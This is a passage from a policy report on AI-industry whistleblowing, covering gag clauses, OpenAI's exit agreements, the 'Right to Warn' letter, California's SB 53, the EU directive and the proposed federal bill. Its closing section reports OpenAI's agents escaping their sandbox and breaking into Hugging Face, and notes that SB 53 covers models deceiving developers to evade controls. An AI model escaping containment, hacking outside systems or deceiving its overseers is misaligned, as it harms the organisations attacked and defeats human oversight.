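A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, and can cover criticism that is true and based entirely on public information. If the tester in the hospital example resigned, a confidentiality agreement alone would let her call the company careless but not share the test results that led her to think so. A non-disparagement clause would also stop her from calling it careless.

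Equity gives the company something to threaten her with. AI developers pay staff partly in shares, which "vest", or become the employee's own, after a set period. An employee of a listed company can then sell her shares on the stock market. In a private company she usually has to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges with chosen investors. In December 2024, for instance, SoftBank was about to buy shares from roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees at $210 each, as Goldman (2024) reported. A private company that controls these sales can therefore put pressure on a former employee without cancelling her shares, by leaving her out of the next one. (Anthropic lost much of this power when it listed its shares in November 2026.)

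An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Devin Kim filed his claims against xAI in a public court, but outsiders might never learn of a dispute that goes to arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues write that companies use such clauses to keep disputes out of view.

The small number of possible employers can also keep an employee quiet, without any contract at all.

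These pressures don't have to be very strong to work. Suppose the tester has $2m of vested equity and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company would find a way to withhold it if she spoke out. Her expected loss is $200,000. Almost all the benefit of speaking out would go to hospitals and their patients, so she is in much the same position as her employer was when it decided against the filters. The threat also costs the company little, because the money it is offering her is money she has already earned.

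### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2024)). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

Documents that Vox published soon afterwards included a separation letter that required leavers to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested shares. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless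 he signed.

OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. His vested equity, which Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2m, made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. His statement about equity may well be true, but the provision could still have done harm, because OpenAI had no need to cancel the equity of people who signed and kept quiet. His claim not to have known is harder to assess, because in April 2023 he signed the incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity, and these allowed OpenAI to cancel it. However, chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. Jason Kwon,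 the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story appeared.

OpenAI reversed the policy on 23 May. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to a memo that NBC Los Angeles quoted from CNBC's reporting. By that account, Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

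OpenAI did not release everyone from the old agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company released "a majority" of past employees. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Such clauses are probably most common in negotiated departures, which are also the departures most likely to follow a serious disagreement. Outsiders cannot easily count the people still bound by one, since some may not be free to mention it.

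The announcement also did not settle who could take part in tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, but this did not answer whether it would exclude its critics. Some former employees took part in the December 2024 sale, so OpenAI was not shutting out everyone who had left. This is some reassurance, but it does not show whether the company could exclude a particular critic.

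Kokotajlo risked the money, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage that he could not have counted on. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to an employee who refused and got no press coverage.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, representatives of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to act against OpenAI over its agreements with employees. The letter, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, referred to a formal complaint already filed. The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can count as impeding.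 According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers' letter said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC.

A company can break the rule without punishing anyone, so the rule is useful against a contract that mainly deters people from reporting. But it covers only reports to the SEC about securities law violations. A tester could use it if OpenAI had misled investors about a model's safety, but probably not if she only thought the model was dangerous.

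On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman about the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of any revised agreements and for the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. He wanted answers by 15 August. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements, but it often closes investigations without saying so, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that the agreements were lawful.

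### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) on 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign under his own name.

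They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns publicly as well, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
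4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most radical, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists, and should reveal no more than necessary. Saunders gives the example of a company that has 30 days to answer a report, after which an employee who has heard nothing could go to a journalist. He would not protect someone who posted the company's intellectual property online without ever trying the process.

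OpenAI has met a good part of the request to allow criticism. Anthropic went further on paper in its October 2024 safety policy, promising that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. No large developer appears to have accepted the principle that employees may publish confidential information when the company's internal process fails. This is unsurprising, because the company would have to let employees judge when that process had failed.

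The signatories' public accusations were fairly general. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo as saying OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first. By then he was free to criticise the company but still bound by a confidentiality agreement. Readers therefore heard a former insider's conclusion without most of the evidence for it, and sceptics could reasonably say he hadn't proved his case.

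### The reporting policies that companies have published

A company that wants employees to raise concerns internally has to tell them who will read their reports and what happens next. OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by June 2024, according to The Decoder, and it published its policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic's policy from the same month let staff anonymously report breaches of its safety framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint was about that officer, it could go to the board instead.

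Both are useful, but they fall short of what the letter asked for, because the company runs the channel. Saunders wants a report to reach every director, a regulator and a technically competent outside body at the same time, so that nobody can bury it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can work out who is calling. By that standard, an officer who is also a co-founder with a large shareholding is a poor recipient, even if he is conscientious.

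Anthropic's channel does have one advantage over a general ethics hotline, which is that it explicitly covers breaches of the safety framework.

AIWI's campaign asked developers to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. OpenAI had done so before the campaign began, and other companies have since published theirs, though it is hard to tell how much the campaign influenced them. Employees can read a public policy without having to ask for it and reveal that they might need it. Outsiders such as the Future of Life Institute can also identify gaps in it.

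### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over its work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, posted the clause against criticism from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for disclosures that British law protects, and that he had raised this formally in September without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

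Current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. They wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had removed the post-employment ban from its terms for new recruits. IBTimes UK points out that new recruits still may not disparage Google while they work there, and that existing contracts are unchanged. Google also said that staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

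The executive's assurance is itself a voluntary commitment. It may be sincere, but his successor could withdraw it, and a former employee would be relying on something she had heard about, not a term in her contract. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that workers told The Washington Post such assurances left them uncertain. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it should lose very little by deleting it.

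British law already voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one employee concluded an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people", but the clause might still bind staff when what they say is not a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure has to contain information that tends to show a crime, a danger to health or something similar, and a researcher who simply says that Google should not work with armies may not be making one.

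### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Developers need confidentiality. A rival could use details of a training method to copy a model that cost billions of dollars. An attacker could use a precise description of an unfixed security flaw, or the prompts from a tester's results.

Companies also need employees to argue frankly. An engineer who expects her messages to appear in a newspaper may stop putting doubts in writing, and might never send a warning like Robbie Miller's email. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish commentary sympathetic to the DeepMind staff, adds that a critic may lack the wider context or disagree with a lawful decision.

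These are good arguments for confidentiality agreements with an exception for reports to a regulator or another body that can keep a secret. They are much weaker arguments for a lifelong ban on criticism, which covers even opinions that reveal no confidential information. Frank argument inside a company also benefits the public less if managers can hear a correct warning, reject it and rely on the contract to keep it private.

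### What the open letters show

AI companies' employees do criticise their industry, often in large numbers, and it would be wrong to describe those who signed two open letters in 2026 as silenced. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in March. In July, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, more than 1,200 at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for a collective slowdown in AI development.

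But signing "Pacing the Frontier" was fairly safe. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of a joint pause, and a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of people for supporting an idea it has endorsed. Asking the whole industry to slow down also doesn't require anyone to reveal a test result or accuse a particular manager. A tester who publishes evidence that her company's new model is unsafe has to do both of these things alone, and probably just before a launch.

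A letter opposing Google's deal with the Pentagon is better evidence, since Google had already signed the deal and plainly did not welcome the criticism. More than 600 employees signed the letter, and several criticised the deal in the press or on social media (Fortune, 2026). They too were objecting to a decision that was already public, so their letter shows that Google tolerates a good deal of dissent, but it does not show how Google would treat a leak.

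Google employees had also signed the July letter. In November, two people at Google DeepMind told The Washington Post about the clause in their contracts and asked not to be named.

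## Laws that protect and reward whistleblowers

The DeepMind researchers could cite the British law on protected disclosures, but employees of American companies have no single federal law of that kind. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the federal statute that protects warnings of danger covers only government staff, while the laws for private-sector workers mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws also require that the report concern a legal violation, though New York's does not.

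The tester in the hospital example may therefore have no claim if her company dismisses her for warning the government, because no general American law required the company to fit the filters. Sayidali and colleagues similarly say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body.

### Attaullah Baig's case against Meta

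Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its parent company, Meta, in September 2025. According to *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025), he claims that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal information and could copy it without leaving a trace, and that intruders took over about 100,000 accounts every day. He says he reported these problems to senior managers in October 2022 and later to Mark Zuckerberg, and that Meta retaliated for two years by giving him worse performance reviews and interfering in his projects. Meta denies retaliating.

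Baig alleges that WhatsApp's users were in danger, but his suit relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law written to protect investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that this law can protect employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or violations of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules. So Baig has to show that he warned Meta about misleading its shareholders.

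In September 2026 a federal judge let Baig pursue only part of his suit against Meta, including the claim based on his reports that the company had broken the SEC's rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). On 27 November a judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim. The judge found that Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew about or suspected his reports accusing Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

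The ruling doesn't establish that Baig's account is true, because at this stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Baig needed four versions of his complaint to get this far. *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* (Eslinger, 2026) describes Meta's October motion, which argued that he still hadn't shown that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports. An employee who uses an anonymous hotline could face the same argument, since the better she hides her identity, the harder it is to prove later that her manager punished her for the report. Baig could rely on executives having suspected him, which helps his case.

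The hospital tester could use Sarbanes-Oxley only if her company or one of its clients were listed and had misled investors. If a listed developer told shareholders that it puts strong safeguards in place before every release, and she knows it doesn't, she may have a claim. She probably has no claim if the developer only warned them that its models might cause harm, as prospectuses tend to do.

### Four laws compared

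Three other laws or proposals come closer to covering dangers from AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to report serious AI safety events, which it calls "critical safety incidents", to the state. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress.

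| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | All employees who report a breach of SB 53; only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
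| **What they can report** | Fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules | A breach of SB 53, or a danger that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1bn of damage | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| **Whom they can tell** | Supervisors, federal agencies, Congress | Managers, an anonymous company channel, the state attorney general, federal authorities | The company or a regulator; the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
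| **Who must prove what** | The employee shows that the report contributed to her punishment; the company must then prove it would have acted anyway | The employee shows a violation; the company must then prove it had legitimate, independent reasons | The employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm; the company must prove it had other reasons | Same as Sarbanes-Oxley |
| **What a winner gets** | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Court orders against the company, legal fees | Varies by country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

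All four laws set a burden of proof that favours employees. An employee rarely has a message in which her manager admits to punishing her, so it helps a great deal if the company has to explain its treatment of her. The laws differ much more in whom they protect and which dangers they cover.

### California's SB 53

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee who reports that the AI developer she works for has broken SB 53 is protected whatever her job. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, she is protected only if she is a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that these incidents include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls,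 if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The hospital tester should qualify. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices that nobody has switched on the monitoring may not qualify, because the definition is ambiguous, according to LawAI. The law also applies only to employment contracts under California law, so it would not protect a tester in London.

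Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An earlier version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, protected employees in general who reported critical risks. The early draft described in AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* counted only risks of at least 100 deaths or $1bn in damage. The final law also covers somewhat smaller disasters, but this helps only the employees who are still eligible for protection.

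The threshold also depends largely on the size of a disaster rather than its probability. The hospital attack would do $2bn of damage, so a warning about it meets the threshold, even though the missing filters raise its probability by only five percentage points, adding $100m of expected harm. A flaw that raised the probability of a $900m attack by 50 points would add $450m of expected harm, but a warning about it would not meet the threshold unless the attack could also kill or injure more than 50 people.

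SB 53 has stronger rules on reporting inside the company. A large developer, which Mondaq defines as one with annual revenue above $500m, must give covered employees a way to report anonymously. According to FindLaw, an employee can use it if she believes in good faith that her information shows a qualifying danger or a breach of SB 53, and the company must update her every month on its investigation. These updates address one of the complaints in the research on silence, since the tester would no longer have to guess whether anyone had read her report.

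The company must also share summaries of reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This makes it harder for a product manager to hide a warning from them. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the company need not tell an officer or director about a report that accuses them. And because companies are racing to release models, a quarterly summary of the tester's report could reach a director after customers have started using the model.

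If a company punishes a whistleblower despite the legal protections, she can ask a court to stop it. According to Mondaq, the court's order stays in force while the company appeals, which matters to someone who can't go several years without a salary.

### The EU's directive

The EU has partly closed the gap by making more conduct illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model without the hospital filters might break the law. The tester would not have to prove a violation, because the Whistleblower Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it.

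She could go straight to a regulator without telling her company first. She could also go public if she had reported to the authorities and nobody had taken appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months, or if she reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. These rules come close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive's protection for people reporting breaches of the AI Act began nine months later, so until then people who used the tool had to rely mainly on staying anonymous.

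The tester's claim would be weaker if the developer had assessed the risk, written down its reasons and judged the remaining danger acceptable, because she would then be disputing a judgement rather than reporting an omission. Her legal protection would also depend on where she works. The AI Office can read a report from San Francisco, but an employee dismissed there would struggle to use a European country's employment law against her employer.

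### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Under the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employee could report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would not need to name a law the company had broken, which LawAI considers the bill's most important feature. Federal law has used the same danger test for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues report that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may report a danger.

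The hospital warning fits this test well. The tester knows what the model does, how attackers would use it and whom they would hurt, which is usually specific enough. The bill would also protect warnings about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that these words would require a whistleblower to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that no comparable law requires both. If the tester's company had installed a cheap filter that stopped a tenth of attacks, it could claim that it had responded appropriately and that she therefore had no protection.

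The burden may be somewhat lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation. The tester might be wrong about the cheap filter and still win. But courts could take years to settle what "appropriately" means, and an employee deciding whether to speak next week can't wait for them. The phrase also does little good, because a company that is already fixing a danger still has no good reason to punish someone for mentioning it.

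The bill would also leave out many outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, and evaluation organisations often test a developer's models under an unpaid partnership. METR, for example, says it takes no money from AI companies. If one of its researchers found that a developer had hidden a test result, the developer could cut off her access, and the bill would give her no claim. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, so this gap could soon affect some of the best-informed outsiders.

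Gitau and colleagues point to a precedent for closing gaps in whistleblower coverage. By 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress amended the law that year to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the law also covered contractors' staff.

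Another weakness of the bill is that its compensation may not cover lost shares. Suppose the tester earns $300,000 a year and has $2m in unvested shares. She wins her case a year after her dismissal and does not want to return. Double back pay would be $600,000, but she has lost $2.3m in salary and shares. A court might count the shares as part of her losses, but Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they want the bill to mention equity.

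$600,000 and some legal fees are small next to the $30m the company would lose to competitors by delaying the model. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For Anthropic, 1% of revenue in the year to September 2026 would be $350m. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the company shows otherwise. As written, the bill doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, even after every official has ignored her.

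The bill has support from both parties but had not become law by early November 2026. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

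The defence bill has moved slowly. The Senate failed to open debate on its version on 14 July, and the House passed its own on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that members of Congress were still pushing at the end of November to add rules on chip exports to the final text. The whistleblower amendment could still be added or dropped at that stage. If Congress passes neither the amendment nor the separate whistleblower bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. The bill could well return, because Democrats will then control both chambers and three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats.

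### Rewards and portals

A reward can leave a whistleblower better off than before, whereas protection can at most restore what she lost. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1m. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. Legal 500 notes that the False Claims Act, a federal law, lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. That could help an employee whose company lied to the Pentagon about testing a model, but only if the government lost money.

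A reward could outweigh the pressure from equity described in the previous section, where the tester's expected loss from speaking out was $200,000. Suppose the law imposed an $80m fine for leaving out the hospital filters, and she thought her report had a one in 20 chance of leading to that fine. A 10% award would be $8m, so her expected reward would be $400,000, twice her expected loss. Without a law requiring the filters, there would be no fine and no award. Rewards for reporting AI dangers therefore depend on legal duties, and on penalties large enough to fund a worthwhile award.

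Rewards may also encourage delay, because an employee who will get a share of the fine has some reason to wait until the violation is bigger and the evidence stronger. Delay may be tolerable for accounting fraud, where investigators can recover some of the money later, but it is much worse when a model could help someone attack a hospital next month. A fixed payment for an early warning that proves correct would suit such cases better.

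California's AB 2021, which the state's privacy regulator sponsored, would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation and offered them awards (CalPrivacy, 2026). Mondaq's *CalPrivacy Supports Bill Providing First of Its Kind Incentives and Protections* puts the awards at between 15% and 33%. They would have applied only to breaches of California's privacy law, which would have suited Baig's complaint about how WhatsApp tracked user data better than a law about shareholders. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) records no action after the Assembly referred the bill to committees in March, and that legislative session is now over.

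New York has invited reports without offering rewards. In September 2026 Letitia James, the state's attorney general, asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal, according to Mondaq. Her request covers warnings about conduct that is unsafe but legal, and New York's employment law is the exception that already protects some of those warnings. James can act on fewer of them. She can enforce data security and anti-hacking laws now, and a state law on AI safety disclosures from January 2027. If the hospital tester used the portal, James could investigate, but she might find no law that required the filters.

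The portal may influence companies even if few people use it. Mondaq's article advises them to expect more complaints, to check that their internal reporting channels work and to train managers not to retaliate. Companies that follow this advice may hear some warnings before the attorney general does.

### Do these laws change behaviour?

Studies of older whistleblower programmes suggest that both protection and rewards bring more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the federal regulator when unemployment benefits rose. Higher benefits reduce the income people lose with a job but don't change how dangerous a workplace is, so this is good evidence that fear of losing income keeps some people quiet. The effect of a given sum is probably much smaller for AI researchers,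 since a few hundred dollars a week would hardly matter to someone who stands to lose $2m in shares.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined how the strength of whistleblowers' financial incentives affected lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also investigated the suits for longer, joined a larger share of them and settled a larger share. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

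More reports are useful only if companies then behave better. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations to the federal government with similar companies that had faced none. The accused companies became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive about avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. Some might have improved anyway, because employees are more likely to complain when conduct is unusually bad, and unusually bad conduct often returns towards normal. Even so, the result suggests that a report can deter a company from further misconduct.

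These studies cover unsafe workplaces, accounting fraud and fraud against the government, not warnings about rare disasters. They suggest that an AI whistleblower law would produce more reports, but provide much less evidence on whether regulators could act on them in time.

### Objections

The laws protect employees who are honestly mistaken, because someone who had to be certain would wait too long to report. Employers worry about false reports, but checking them can still be well worth the money, as in the earlier example, where about 70% of testers' warnings were wrong. Courts also reject unsupported claims. National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026) describes a case, separate from Baig's, in which a judge dismissed a group of users' privacy claims against WhatsApp in July 2026. The claims relied on unnamed whistleblowers without explaining how those people knew what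 they claimed. This rule protects companies from rumours, but it also means that an insider who reveals too little about herself may not be believed.

Leaks of a tester's results are a more serious concern for AI companies. SB 53 and the federal bill reduce this risk by directing reports to officials and managers instead of the public. But the federal bill allows an employee to tell any member of Congress, whose office may be less secure than an agency's encrypted portal. Congress could limit the risk by letting employees describe the danger to members and give the technical details only to an agency with secure systems.

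Some employers also fear that staff will skip internal channels and go straight to the government. The Dodd-Frank Act unintentionally encourages this, because its anti-retaliation rules protect only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). SB 53 and the federal bill avoid this problem by protecting internal reports as well. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally, so many people seem to prefer it. But going straight to a regulator may be sensible if a dangerous model is about to be released.

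The hardest objection to answer is that agencies may not understand the reports they receive. If a tester sends the attorney general a correct warning about a model's hacking ability, the office may have nobody who can verify it. CalPrivacy already gets about 150 consumer complaints a week and supported AB 2021 partly to attract more technically sophisticated informants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026). An agency still needs staff who can assess the better evidence these informants send.

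California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch welcome this as a sign that the state is taking the problem seriously. One expert could check whether a company ran a test it claims to have run, but would need access to the model and a team able to repeat the test to judge how much the missing filters matter.

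## Duties to publish, report and be audited

Even a regulator with many AI experts can punish a company only for breaching a legal duty. Such a duty has three parts: a law names an act, someone checks whether the company has done it, and the company is penalized if it hasn't. The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 named acts, some of them quite clearly, but lacked the checks and penalties.

In the hospital example, the most direct duty would be to fit the filters. Legislators have generally avoided rules that specific. Their laws mostly require developers to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong.

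### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models they use only internally. The Seoul commitments included a similar promise, but SB 53 also requires a company to "comply with" its framework. A developer that promised the hospital filters in its framework and then left them out would break the law. Falsely claiming to have fitted them would be a second violation, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

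SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report before they release a new model or at the same time. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing the model's report, and explained that the early version was experimental. That explanation would probably fail under SB 53, which treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless their access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

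The company must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company sets. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get a yearly report on incidents with anonymised, combined figures.

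SB 53 sets few requirements for the quality of a framework. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no standards for what companies disclose and only required them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised filters could therefore drop the promise, release the model the next day and justify the change a few weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the law in effect requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

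### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq, it will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue those that don't. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

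The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, which gives it two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

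In the hospital example, the EU is the only one of these places that could require the filters even if the developer had never promised them. The Commission would have to show that leaving them out was an inadequate response to a systemic risk, and the developer could dispute that.

### An attack below the threshold

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

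Two of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A third requires a catastrophe, such as $1bn of damage, and none occurred. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, could have applied.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is open to argument, because the exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have had to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove for an attack that did limited damage.

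A report might not have told the state much. SB 53 requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and OpenAI published more than that within days. Compulsory reports matter more when nobody outside the company has noticed the incident. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

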